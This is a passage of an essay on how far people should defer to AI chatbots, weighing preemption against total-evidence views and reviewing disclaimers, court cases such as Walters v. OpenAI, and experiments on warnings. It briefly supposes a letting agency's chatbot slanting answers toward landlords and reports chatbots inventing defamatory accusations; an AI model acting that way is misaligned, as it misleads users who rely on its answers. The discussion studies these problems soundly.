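The philosopher Sofia Bokros has a simpler answer, which is to compare how sure you are of the two conflicting beliefs. You may be 99% sure that your doctor knows better than you on any medical question, but 99.9999% sure that you shouldn't take 4,000 pills. The weaker belief should give way, so you stop treating her as an authority on this question. The total evidence view gives the same result by arithmetic. A doctor who is right 99% of the time provides odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the pills, but you started at about a million to one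 against them, so you end at about 10,000 to one against. This view also explains why you should accept the answer about the rope. Your feeling that the gap must be tiny doesn't justify odds anywhere near a million to one, because feelings about very large circles are often wrong.

Lackey's other objections concern corrupt authorities. People who grow up among white supremacists will tend to choose white supremacists as their authorities, and preemption seems to leave them no way to correct the mistake. Jäger replies that such leaders aren't authorities if an authority must actually be better placed to know. He admits that this doesn't help their followers in practice. The total evidence view may not help them much either, because most of the reasons they would weigh come from the same community.

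Lackey also discusses doctors who abuse their patients' trust, including a gynaecologist who assaulted thousands of patients over 30 years. If such a doctor says that what he is doing is standard practice, must the patient believe him? Hexsel answers that preemption applies to what experts actually believe, and this doctor is lying. The doctor's conduct may also give the patient plenty of evidence of the lie that doesn't depend on medical knowledge.

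Hexsel's reply is hard to apply to chatbots. A letting agency could instruct its chatbot to favour landlords, and the chatbot would give slanted answers whether or not it had any beliefs to misreport. A better reply is that the chatbot's general record no longer applies. The odds of 9 to 1 came from a chatbot without those instructions, so a tenant who knows about the instructions has no reason to use those odds for this one. A tenant who doesn't know about them will be misled whether she preempts or weighs.

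### How much weighing is worth

Bokros approaches the dispute by asking which policy makes people's credences most accurate. A common measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between a credence and the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. Lower scores are better. If I am 90% sure of a claim, I score 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

In the 100-question example, Maya gains little by weighing her own weak evidence. If she always takes the chatbot's answer and is 90% sure of it, her average score is 0.0900, where lower is better. If she weighs her hunches correctly, it is 0.0887. But if she treats her hunches as right 80% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, her average score rises to about 0.101, which is worse than if she had ignored them completely. If she overrated them so much that she thought them better than the chatbot, she would follow them in every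 disagreement and get only 60 questions right.

I think this is the best practical argument for preemption. A person with only a vague opinion can gain little by weighing it and can lose much more by weighing it badly. People often give human advisers too little weight. The argument doesn't extend to strong evidence that the source has missed, such as Maya's email, because ignoring it can be a large mistake.

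Bokros finds that complete deference gives the most accurate credences if two conditions hold: you are certain that the source is better placed than you are, and you have no evidence that it lacks. Since hardly anyone can be certain about a source, she proposes a weighted rule for other cases:

new credence = (q × source's credence) + ((1 − q) × own credence)

Here q is how confident a person is that the source is better placed. Suppose Maya's credence was 0.4 before asking, and deferring completely to the chatbot's yes would raise it to 0.9. She should end at 0.875 if she is 95% sure that the chatbot is better placed, and at 0.75 if she is only 70% sure. Bokros concludes that the total evidence view is right in nearly every real case, because a person's own opinion should affect the result unless q is exactly 1. But with most experts, q should be so high that the person's own opinion barely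 matters. The rule doesn't cover Maya's email, since it assumes that she has no extra evidence.

*Zagzebski, Authority, and Faith* (Dougherty, 2014) also recommends an average, but bases the weights on how much more expert the source is. If Maria's opinion deserves twice the weight of mine, and she is 80% sure of something while I am 90% sure, I should end up 83% sure ((0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3). Dougherty objects that under preemption my own reasoning counts fully until the expert is far enough ahead of me, and then suddenly counts for nothing. With an average, the weight of my reasoning shrinks gradually as the gap in expertise grows.

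Averaging also goes wrong when independent sources agree. If Maya's independent hunch agrees with the chatbot, she should be 93% sure, which is more than either justifies alone. An average always falls between the two, so the weaker source's agreement would leave her less sure than the stronger source alone would. Averaging suits someone who is unsure which of two assessments to use, but combining two independent pieces of evidence requires multiplying the odds.

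Dougherty sees only two situations in which people should disregard their own reasoning. In one, they are certain that they have no idea what they are doing, which he thinks is never quite true. In the other, they haven't started reasoning yet and learn that someone else is so much better at it that starting would be a waste of time. He suspects that preemption is attractive because of the second situation. Avoiding wasted time is a good reason not to spend an afternoon on tenancy law, but it is a practical reason and doesn't affect the worth of evidence that a person already has.

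### Lange's case for weighing AI answers

In October 2025, Lange applied the debate to AI systems that are more reliable than their users in some field. He calls the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons "AI Preemptionism". The view has some attractions that deferring to human experts in this way lacks, because in narrow fields an AI system doesn't get tired, may avoid some human biases, and can improve much faster than a person. But Lange argues that three of the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system.

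The first is that authorities don't know everything. Lange thinks that because AI systems are often right and hard to see into, users will assume the systems have already considered whatever they might add. Maya would have realized, if she had stopped to think, that the chatbot hadn't read the email, but its answer sounded final. But this weakness is unusually easy to fix for anyone who notices it, because telling a chatbot what it has missed is much easier than getting a second appointment with a doctor.

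Lange's second objection develops Lackey's worry about corrupt communities. AI systems can shape what people see and believe without people noticing. Human experts sometimes hesitate, contradict themselves or break the rules of their profession, and Lange thinks that AI systems don't give users such clear signs of failure. That is too strong for chatbots, which can express doubt and do contradict themselves, but Kelly and colleagues' test showed that they don't give these signs reliably.

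The third is that a doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an AI system's unexplained diagnosis is left with no reasons for it. This applies best to systems that only label a scan. Maya's chatbot gave reasons, some of which she could have checked against her lease. A chatbot's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, but a user can still judge whether those reasons support the answer.

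Lange therefore rejects AI Preemptionism for a total evidence view, on which an AI system's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He says that a user should withhold deference, or reconsider it, in any of four situations:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making mistakes.
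3. A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees with it.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. Lange thinks that few current systems easily qualify as authorities, because an authority needs sustained accuracy, regular checks and a way for users to notice when one of the four conditions applies. Systems that read medical images come closest, if they have been through rigorous clinical testing and let doctors question odd results.

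The problem with the word "otherwise" is that an observer could rarely tell a user following Lange from one following Grundmann. If none of the four conditions applies, Maya should adopt the chatbot's answer, whatever her own remaining reasons suggest. Under Constantin and Grundmann's narrower preemption, she should do nearly the same. They also exempt questions outside the source's field and evidence the source has missed, and Grundmann lets laypeople use the disagreement of other experts.

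Lange still differs from preemptionists in wanting users to keep considering their own reasons, and so to keep looking for grounds to stop deferring. He thinks this helps professionals keep their skills and gives an argument for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral values. Preemptionists can accept some of this, because they think a user still has a replaced reason, though it no longer counts on that question. The two views also differ about confidence. If Maya's hunch contributes, as Lange's definition requires, it should lower her confidence from 90% to 86%, but his rule is only that she defers. So as a rule for choosing an answer, his default amounts to preemption with exceptions. It fits his total evidence view best as a shortcut, which works because a user's remaining reasons will rarely outweigh a reliable source.

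Read that way, the fourth condition is too easy to meet. Suppose Maya's only independent reason is that the landlord seemed friendly, which is one and a half times more likely if he must repay than if he need not. The chatbot probably didn't consider this, so under Lange's rule she should withhold or reconsider deference. But the odds are still 6 to 1 for the chatbot's answer, so she should accept it. The condition ought to depend on how strong the missed reason is compared with the source's record.

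The email easily passes that stricter test. But at 43%, Maya shouldn't be confident that the landlord must repay either. She should suspend judgment and show the chatbot the email, following Lange's suggestion that a user can prompt the system for an updated assessment. If its answer is still yes and it explains why the promise doesn't bind her landlord, it has taken the email into account, and she would need a new reason to resist its answer.

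## What a disclaimer could change in principle

Maya had one reason for doubt on her screen the whole time: a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. We have not yet weighed it separately. Whether it should have counted for anything depends on what a reader can learn from such a notice.

### Wording and frequency

Chatbot disclaimers are usually short and general. According to AEI, an American think tank, the judge in a 2025 defamation case noted OpenAI's repeated warnings that "ChatGPT can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information". *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues) gives "AI can make mistakes" as an example of nonspecific wording. Neither warning specifies how often mistakes happen or on which subjects.

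A chatbot can also put a disclaimer in the answer itself. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions, three times each, to models from 2022 to 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, whose rate ranged from 80.7% on mental health to 0.3% on medication. The researchers reached the models through programming interfaces, so the counts exclude any notice that a website shows below the chat.

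In July 2025, Reis and colleagues gave four models 227 real queries from people with undiagnosed symptoms. Of the 908 answers, 97% advised seeing a medical professional, and fewer than 1% had neither a disclaimer nor a referral. This is compatible with Sharma and colleagues' seemingly opposite result, because Reis and colleagues counted "see your doctor" as a disclaimer and Sharma and colleagues did not. It seems that by 2025 models had mostly stopped writing "I am not a doctor" but still told people with symptoms to see one.

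A chatbot can refer a patient to a doctor without casting doubt on its own answer, just as a doctor might tell a friend to get a mole looked at without doubting her own advice. The models did refer patients more often when the query was more urgent. They plainly advised seeing a professional in 156 of the 160 answers to the most urgent queries, but also in at least 177 of the 308 answers to the least urgent ones, for which the researchers thought online advice was enough to begin with. A patient could therefore learn fairly little about how serious her symptoms were from advice to see a doctor. Advice to go at once was much more informative, since only 15 of the 213 answers that gave it concerned the least urgent queries.

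### Assurance, evidence and responsibility

A disclaimer might withdraw the assurance that an answer is true, give evidence about how reliable the answer is, or move responsibility for mistakes to the user. People often confuse these, but they have different effects on what the user should believe.

Withdrawing an assurance matters most on the assurance view, which holds that a speaker's vouching for a claim is itself a reason to believe it. If the chatbot's maker had vouched for the answer, a notice telling Maya not to rely on it would remove that reason but leave any others she had. For example, if she trusted the chatbot because it had been right about similar questions before, the notice would not change that record.

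Moving responsibility changes what Maya risks. A solicitor who gives careless advice may have to compensate her client, whereas a disclaimer may leave Maya to bear any loss herself. That gives her a good reason to check the answer before she gives up her deposit, but no reason to think it false, just as a forecast of sunshine is no less likely to be right because the forecaster won't compensate anyone for a ruined picnic.

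Under Zagzebski's test, authority rests on the user's own judgment of the source, so a disclaimer can affect whether Maya should believe the answer only by giving her evidence about the source's reliability. Its other two functions can affect whether she should believe it only if they also provide such evidence.

A disclaimer can sometimes be evidence that a product is unreliable, because a company that won't stand behind its product may know of problems with it. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) asks whether Visa will take responsibility when its AI buys something a customer doesn't want, and adds, "if Visa won't, why would anyone trust the system?" A refusal is stronger evidence when it is selective. If a builder guarantees the roof but not the extension, the customer has a reason to doubt the extension. A chatbot maker that disclaims every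 answer gives much weaker evidence, because it would have good legal reasons to do so even if only one answer in a thousand were wrong. At millions of answers a day, paying for those mistakes could still ruin the company.

### Asserting and disowning at once

It is odd to tell Maya that the landlord may keep her deposit and then add that this might be false. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it is." Both halves could be true, but nobody could sensibly assert them together, because asserting that it's raining presents the speaker as believing it.

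Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation, made a similar complaint. In a brief quoted in Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he compared the company to a neighbourhood gossip who begins, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …"

The comparison is unfair to a general notice in one respect, because the gossip's preamble concerns the particular rumour she is about to repeat and suggests that she hasn't checked it. A notice under every answer is closer to an author's remark in a preface that the book surely contains errors. The author believes each sentence in the book, and also believes that at least one of them is false. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Philosophers have discussed this puzzle since D. C. Makinson described it in 1965.

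Degrees of confidence mostly explain how an author can believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains an error. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, she is 99% sure of each, and any mistakes are independent. The chance that all 300 are true is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so she should be about 95% sure that the book contains an error, even though she is still 99% sure of each claim. Similarly, if a chatbot is right 90% of the time, 50 independent answers will almost certainly include a mistake, but each answer is still 90% likely to be right.

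A clear answer doesn't contradict a general notice below it saying that the chatbot can make mistakes, but the notice can't identify a particular mistake. A publisher who finds an error on page 40 can put a correction slip in the book, and a reader learns far more from the slip than from a preface saying the book may contain errors.

The comparison with an author also has limits. An author has presumably considered each claim and stands by it, but nobody at the company that made the chatbot has considered Maya's deposit. Authors tend to write that any remaining errors are their own, whereas a chatbot's disclaimer, if it shifts responsibility at all, shifts it to the reader.

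### A warning on every answer

Suppose again that Maya's chatbot is right 90% of the time. This is plausible for current systems, since Schneier on Security cites tests from 2026 in which Google's AI summaries had mistakes about 10% of the time.

A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help readers tell the right answers from the wrong ones. If a chatbot gets nine out of ten answers right, the odds that a given answer is right are 9 to 1 with or without the disclaimer.

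A disclaimer can still correct a reader who overestimates the chatbot's accuracy, and that correction may matter a great deal. Suppose Maya wrongly thinks that the chatbot is right 99% of the time. Even after counting the email at 12 to 1 against the landlord, as before, she would be 89% sure that he may keep the deposit (odds of 99 to 12). If the notice lowered her estimate of the chatbot's accuracy to 90%, she would be back at 43%, and her conclusion would be reversed even though the notice contains no information about her case.

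A disclaimer can make a reader trust a chatbot's answers less only if she learns something from it. Most adults have heard that chatbots make mistakes, and someone who already allows for them should not lower her estimate again each time she sees the disclaimer. The usual wording, "can make mistakes", also gives no error rate, so it is as true of a source that is wrong once in ten answers as of one that is wrong once in ten thousand.

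A disclaimer may make a reader correct too far. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, a reader who is 99% sure of every answer averages 0.098 on the Brier score, where lower is better, and a reader who is 90% sure averages 0.090. If the disclaimer lowers the second reader's confidence to 75%, her average rises to about 0.113, which is worse than the overconfident reader's. A notice that about one answer in ten is wrong would help both readers, provided that the figure was true of the questions they ask. A single figure for recipes, spelling and tenancy law together would not meet that condition.

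This section describes how readers should use a disclaimer, but they may not use it that way. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports on a June 2026 review that found disclaimers had only weak and mixed effects.

### A flag on some answers

A warning that appears on some answers and not others can do more. Suppose the same chatbot flags doubtful answers, and the flag appears on 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong:

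| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 60 | 150 | 60% |
| Not flagged | 810 | 40 | 850 | 95% |
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 1,000 | 90% |

A reader who knows these rates should be 60% confident in a flagged answer and about 95% confident in any other. She now has some idea of where the chatbot's mistakes are, although it is no more accurate than before. If she has time to check 150 answers, she will find 60 mistakes by checking the flagged ones, compared with about 15 if she picks answers at random.

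The flag also changes how much Maya's own reasons count. Her weak hunch that the landlord must repay hardly mattered against odds of 9 to 1. The flag lowers those odds to 9 to 6, and the hunch then makes them even, so she should suspend judgment. The calculation assumes the hunch and the flag are independent, but it shows why a user shouldn't discard her own opinion before she knows whether the source is doubtful.

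Most flagged answers are right, so a reader who rejects them all loses 90 right answers to avoid 60 wrong ones. The other 40 of the 100 mistakes carry no flag, and a reader who assumes unflagged answers are right will miss all of them.

Flags also lose their value if the developer uses them too freely, and a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to do this. Suppose it sets the threshold so low that the flag appears on 90% of wrong answers and 60% of right ones. The flag now catches more mistakes, but it appears on 630 of the 1,000 answers, and about 86% of those are right, close to the 90% for all answers.

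Sharma and colleagues want every health-related answer to include a medical disclaimer adapted to the seriousness of the question and the likelihood of misunderstanding. A disclaimer can help patients decide how far to believe an answer only if it varies with how likely the answer is to be wrong. A fixed sentence in every answer can't do this. Adapting the disclaimer to seriousness would help patients see where a mistake would do most harm, which is useful, but a mistake about a serious illness isn't necessarily more likely than one about a cold. The models Sharma and colleagues tested already adapted to seriousness to some extent, adding disclaimers more often for high-risk medical images, such as mammograms that suggested cancer, than for low-risk ones.

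How well a flag could do that depends on what information the system has. Developers could use the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues measured, but these may not help with a mistake caused by a document the model hasn't seen. If the chatbot flags such mistakes no more often than right answers, Maya can't take the absence of a flag as a sign that the email doesn't matter. A condition in the answer, such as "unless your landlord has agreed otherwise in writing", would have helped her more than any confidence estimate, because it would have sent her back to the email.

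### Disclaimers in court

Maya wants to know whether the answer is true, while judges must decide who pays for a false one or who has to stop publishing it.

The most discussed case on disclaimers is Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights foundation, and ChatGPT invented an accusation that Walters had embezzled the foundation's money. Walters sued for defamation, and the judge ruled for OpenAI. According to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, she held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it, partly because Riehl had seen repeated disclaimers.

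Riehl had much more than a general notice. He knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce what the court called "flat-out fictional responses". AEI adds that ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the link he gave it and had no information from the period of the lawsuit. Those warnings were much more like a flag than a notice because they concerned this specific request. They were also much stronger evidence, since a system that can't open a document is unlikely to summarise it correctly. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The judge relied on all of this together, so the ruling doesn't show what a general notice would have achieved alone.

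OpenAI would have won even without that argument. The judge found no evidence that it had been negligent or had acted with the "actual malice" that American law requires when the plaintiff is a public figure, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. The judge considered the disclaimers again when ruling on malice, and counted OpenAI's efforts to warn users in its favour. Those efforts were evidence of how the company behaved, so they would have counted even if Riehl had never read the warnings.

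According to the blog, if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits of this kind can no longer succeed. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that the reasoning will last. The more people trust AI in daily life, the harder it is to argue that a reasonable user doesn't take its output as fact, whatever the disclaimer says.

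*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, is often cited on the other side, although it did not involve a warning about the chatbot. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The answer linked to a page stating that the airline would not grant the fare after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot, and that customers did not have to check one part of a company's website against another. It awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

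Air Canada also cited its contract terms but failed to produce them, so the tribunal never had to decide whether a suitable term would have protected it. The finding on reliance does not extend to Maya either. Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's own refunds, which the airline was very well placed to know about, whereas Maya's chatbot did not speak for her landlord.

In 2026 two German courts held businesses responsible for AI output. One of them, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled in May on Google's AI summaries, which had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that sensible users could check a summary against its links and knew they had to, because nobody should trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could have discovered the truth. It compared the summary to a headline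 that people read without reading the article. Nothing in the summary indicated that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to check it. The court therefore didn't decide what a visible warning would have changed.

It also argued that if everyone regarded the summaries as unreliable and checked every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it. This is a problem for a general notice, which gives readers the same reason to check every answer. A good flag largely avoids the problem. In the example above, a reader who checked only the flagged answers would check 150 of the 1,000 and could use the rest with 95% confidence. Google plans to appeal the ruling, according to Jacqueline So's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (2026).

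In the other German case, heard by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a chatbot on a cosmetic practice's website falsely described two doctors as specialists. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court held the doctors responsible and, like the Canadian tribunal, refused to treat the chatbot as a third party. The court allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper also describes a 2025 California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. These rules stop a business from blaming its chatbot, but they don't settle whether the business can protect itself by warning customers.

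American courts may soon have to settle that. In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in Illinois that its summaries could not have defamed a man, because ordinary users who saw the disclaimers would not believe that the summaries conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The argument is hard to reconcile with offering the summaries as a way to find things out. It also holds only if ordinary users are about as wary as Riehl was.

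In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a case in the Delaware Superior Court, the activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools repeatedly produced false statements that he had committed crimes. According to Starbuck, someone who had used one of the tools told him they believed he had joined the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google pointed to a disclaimer. In July the judge refused to dismiss the case, but she was deciding only whether the complaint was adequate, and the complaint didn't mention a disclaimer. The ruling therefore doesn't settle how much legal weight a disclaimer would carry.

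Even a clear rule on disclaimers wouldn't settle what users should believe. The order that the publishers won in Munich doesn't depend on whether Google was at fault or whether any reader reasonably believed the summary. Walters would have lost for lack of damages even if Riehl had had excellent grounds to believe ChatGPT. Moffatt comes closest to Maya's question, because a claim for negligent misrepresentation depends on whether the customer reasonably relied on what the company told them. But the tribunal considered this to decide whether an airline should pay for its own mistake. If a court ruled that the notice under Maya's answer was void, she might be able to claim compensation from the chatbot's maker, but the ruling wouldn't make it any more likely that the landlord was entitled to her deposit.

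## What experiments found about disclaimers and more specific warnings

In principle, a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes should affect only readers who expected fewer mistakes, and a flag on doubtful answers should have a larger effect. In practice, readers may ignore these warnings or overreact to them. Experimenters test this by showing a warning to only some people, then comparing how the two groups judge or use the AI's answers.

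### How to read these experiments

Many of these experiments only ask people how trustworthy or credible they find an answer, which is a poor guide to whether they would follow it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of the research, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish three things that studies often conflate. Maya might suspect that the chatbot is wrong (skepticism), look up the rule on a tenants' website (verification), and still give up her claim because of the chatbot's answer (reliance). Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured skepticism directly. So when a warning fails, it is often unclear whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it and did nothing.

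An experiment also needs some wrong answers, because if every answer is right, people who ignore the warning do better than people who heed it. Researchers therefore often plant mistakes. For example, the laboratory study *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) put plausible falsehoods into a chatbot's replies and measured how far these influenced people's finished work.

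If people didn't notice the warning, the experiment may show that it was easy to miss, but not that its content was useless.

The most important thing to check is whether a warning made people rely less on wrong answers only or on all answers. Suppose people follow 90% of a chatbot's right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. One warning lowers these figures to 70% and 60%, and another to 88% and 60%. Both reduce over-reliance (following wrong answers) by 20 points. But if the chatbot gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, people given the first warning follow 20 fewer wrong answers and 180 fewer right ones, while those given the second follow 20 fewer wrong answers and only 18 fewer right ones. Experimenters often make about half the answers wrong, which hides much of this loss of right answers.

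Lowering trust across the board is a doubtful aim. Yazan and colleagues found that people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a warning that made everyone a little more suspicious would help when the chatbot was wrong and hurt when it was right.

### General disclaimers and people's opinions of an answer

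The German researchers who compared a chatbot with a scientist had tested a disclaimer a few months earlier, in October 2023. They showed 508 adults a chat between a user and a chatbot, using the same sunscreen scenario. One group also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be poor.

The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. The differences were about a seventh and an eighth of a standard deviation. The disclaimer made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the effect was below the minimum size the researchers had decided in advance to count.

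Fifty-five percent of the participants failed a check on whether they had noticed the information about data sources. Excluding them didn't produce a significant result either, but that left only about 230 people, so the researchers could easily have missed a small effect. The study shows that this disclaimer hardly changed people's opinions, but because the chatbot's information was correct, it doesn't show that they would have accepted a false answer.

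Lermann Henestrosa and Kimmerle (2025), in *Always Check Important Information!*, found much the same in three experiments with AI-generated scientific information. In the first, credibility did not differ between disclaimers describing AI's strengths and those describing its limitations. In the third, people who saw a basic disclaimer gave about the same ratings as people who saw none, but disclaimers about strengths and about limitations both raised credibility. The disclaimer about limitations may have done so because readers take candour about faults as a sign of honesty. Henestrosa's dissertation, *Perceptions of AI in Science Communication* (2025), which includes these experiments, suggests that readers may not much care whether a person or an AI wrote a text.

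Labeling posts as AI-generated can make readers slightly worse at telling true ones from false ones. In spring 2024, researchers in China showed 433 people eight short health posts written by GPT-4, four true and four false. Some of the posts, chosen at random, carried a red label identifying them as AI-generated. People rated true posts about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when they had the label, and they rated false posts higher. The label was accurate, but it didn't indicate which posts were true.

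In a survey reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents gave low ratings to phrases such as "AI can make mistakes". Most of them already knew that it could. They preferred wording that told them what to do, such as "double-check for accuracy". The paper advises developers to avoid repeating vague warnings. But people may like a warning and still not act on it, so this evidence is useful mainly for choosing which wordings to test.

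### General disclaimers and behaviour

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports the most direct test of the usual disclaimer, a randomised trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student chose between two possible diagnoses in each of three cases. After each choice, the researchers showed the student feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, in favour of the other diagnosis, and the student could switch. Some students saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information.

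The warning made no detectable difference, with students switching 15.9% of the time with it and 15.3% without it. But the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, since the results are compatible with the warning halving the odds of a switch or more than doubling them. Students relied on the AI very little even without the warning. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a warning could hardly reduce it. This explanation would not apply to the puzzle experiments, where people who consulted a chatbot followed most of its wrong answers. Because the researchers made every case fit both diagnoses, the trial also can't show whether a warning helps people reject bad advice in particular.

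In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger warning, designed to lower people's trust in AI-generated information before they read any. In two experiments with 1,223 people, they found that a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the advance warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Debunking the article afterwards did help, according to the Royal Society's release on the study. A correction is the most specific kind of warning, but someone has to know which claim is false before writing it.

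Two earlier experiments found more favourable results for disclaimers. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studied 199 students on a university databases course in Canada. The students answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with help from a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

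The tutor's help on this question was mostly poor. Students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, while their confidence in their answers rose. Scores fell by 0.05 among students who saw the reminders and 0.14 among those who didn't. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the reminders had no effect, so it is suggestive at best. The experiment also can't show whether the reminders would have put students off good advice, because the tutor gave little of it. One student wanted nearly the opposite of a disclaimer, a guarantee that any mistakes "are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

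Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested both good and bad advice. They gave 400 Americans two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars in which to estimate the number of chickpeas or jelly beans. People answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for right answers. Whether the advice was good or bad was random. One group saw plain advice, and each of the others saw one of three modified versions:

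- The same advice ended with a disclaimer, which asked people to verify the information and added that "I may not have complete information about your context".
- Coloured highlighting marked the words that the model had been unsure of.
- The advice led towards an answer without stating it, so people had to take the last step themselves.

The figures below cover only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice. For the estimates, advice counted as good if it was closer to the truth than the person's own guess, and a person counted as following it if they moved more than halfway towards it.

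| Advice | Logic: followed good | Logic: followed bad | Estimates: followed good | Estimates: followed bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only change that significantly improved how well people told good advice from bad. With it, they followed good advice 1.6 times as often as bad, compared with 1.2 times for plain advice. Among people who followed the advice, confidence also rose less when it was bad. This is the best evidence for disclaimers, but it is weak. Each logic percentage comes from roughly 100 answers or fewer, and this was the only one of twelve such comparisons across the two tasks to show a significant improvement, so luck may explain it. On the estimates,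 the disclaimer made no reliable difference to how well people told good advice from bad.

If the effect is real, several things could explain why this disclaimer worked and the medical students' warning did not. People initially followed more than half of the bad advice on the logic questions, so they had more room to improve. The disclaimer was also part of the reply and included an instruction to check the advice against their own problem. For Maya, "I may not have complete information about your context" would have been much more useful than "can make mistakes", because it describes what was wrong with the answer she received. This wording can help even if it appears under every answer, because a user who has read it knows what kind of mistake to look for.

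The participants in these experiments all saw the warnings only briefly, whereas someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has seen its notice hundreds of times. Bo, Wan and Anderson note that people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, and suggest that disclaimers may work best for new users.

### Marking doubtful words and answers

Highlighting should have an advantage over a disclaimer because it varies with each answer. Bo, Wan and Anderson coloured a word red if the model had given it less than about a 37% chance of coming next, and pink if the chance was between about 37% and 61%. On the logic questions, people who saw the colours followed bad advice less often, but they also seemed to follow good advice less often. On the estimates, they were significantly less likely to adopt good advice in full.

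One reason may be that the colours showed uncertainty about words rather than claims. A model may split probability between "landlord" and "owner" when either would be correct, or assign high probability to every word of a false sentence. A reader who takes red to mean "probably false" will then distrust the wrong parts of the answer. People who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice than after judging it correctly.

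Losing good advice matters more when the chatbot is accurate. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no questions about deposits, Maya and the chatbot disagreed on 42, and the chatbot was right on 36 of them. If highlighting changed her behaviour as much as it changed people's answers to the logic questions, she would reject about five more right answers but only about one more wrong answer. The apparent drop in following good advice on the logic questions could be due to chance, so the example shows only what could happen if the drop is real.

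Leaving the answer implicit reduced over-reliance in both tasks, but on the estimates, the share of good advice that people followed also fell, from 80% to 45%. This drop was not statistically significant in the paper's analysis. On a looser definition of following, which counts any move towards the advice, the share fell from 91% to 67%, and that drop was clearly significant. People also spent much longer on the advice. Some may have decided that finishing the calculation was not worth the trouble.

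A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI's answer when it began with different phrases. As Blanchard and colleagues describe the task, people answering trivia questions could take the model's answer or look the answer up themselves. The differences were enormous:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
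| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

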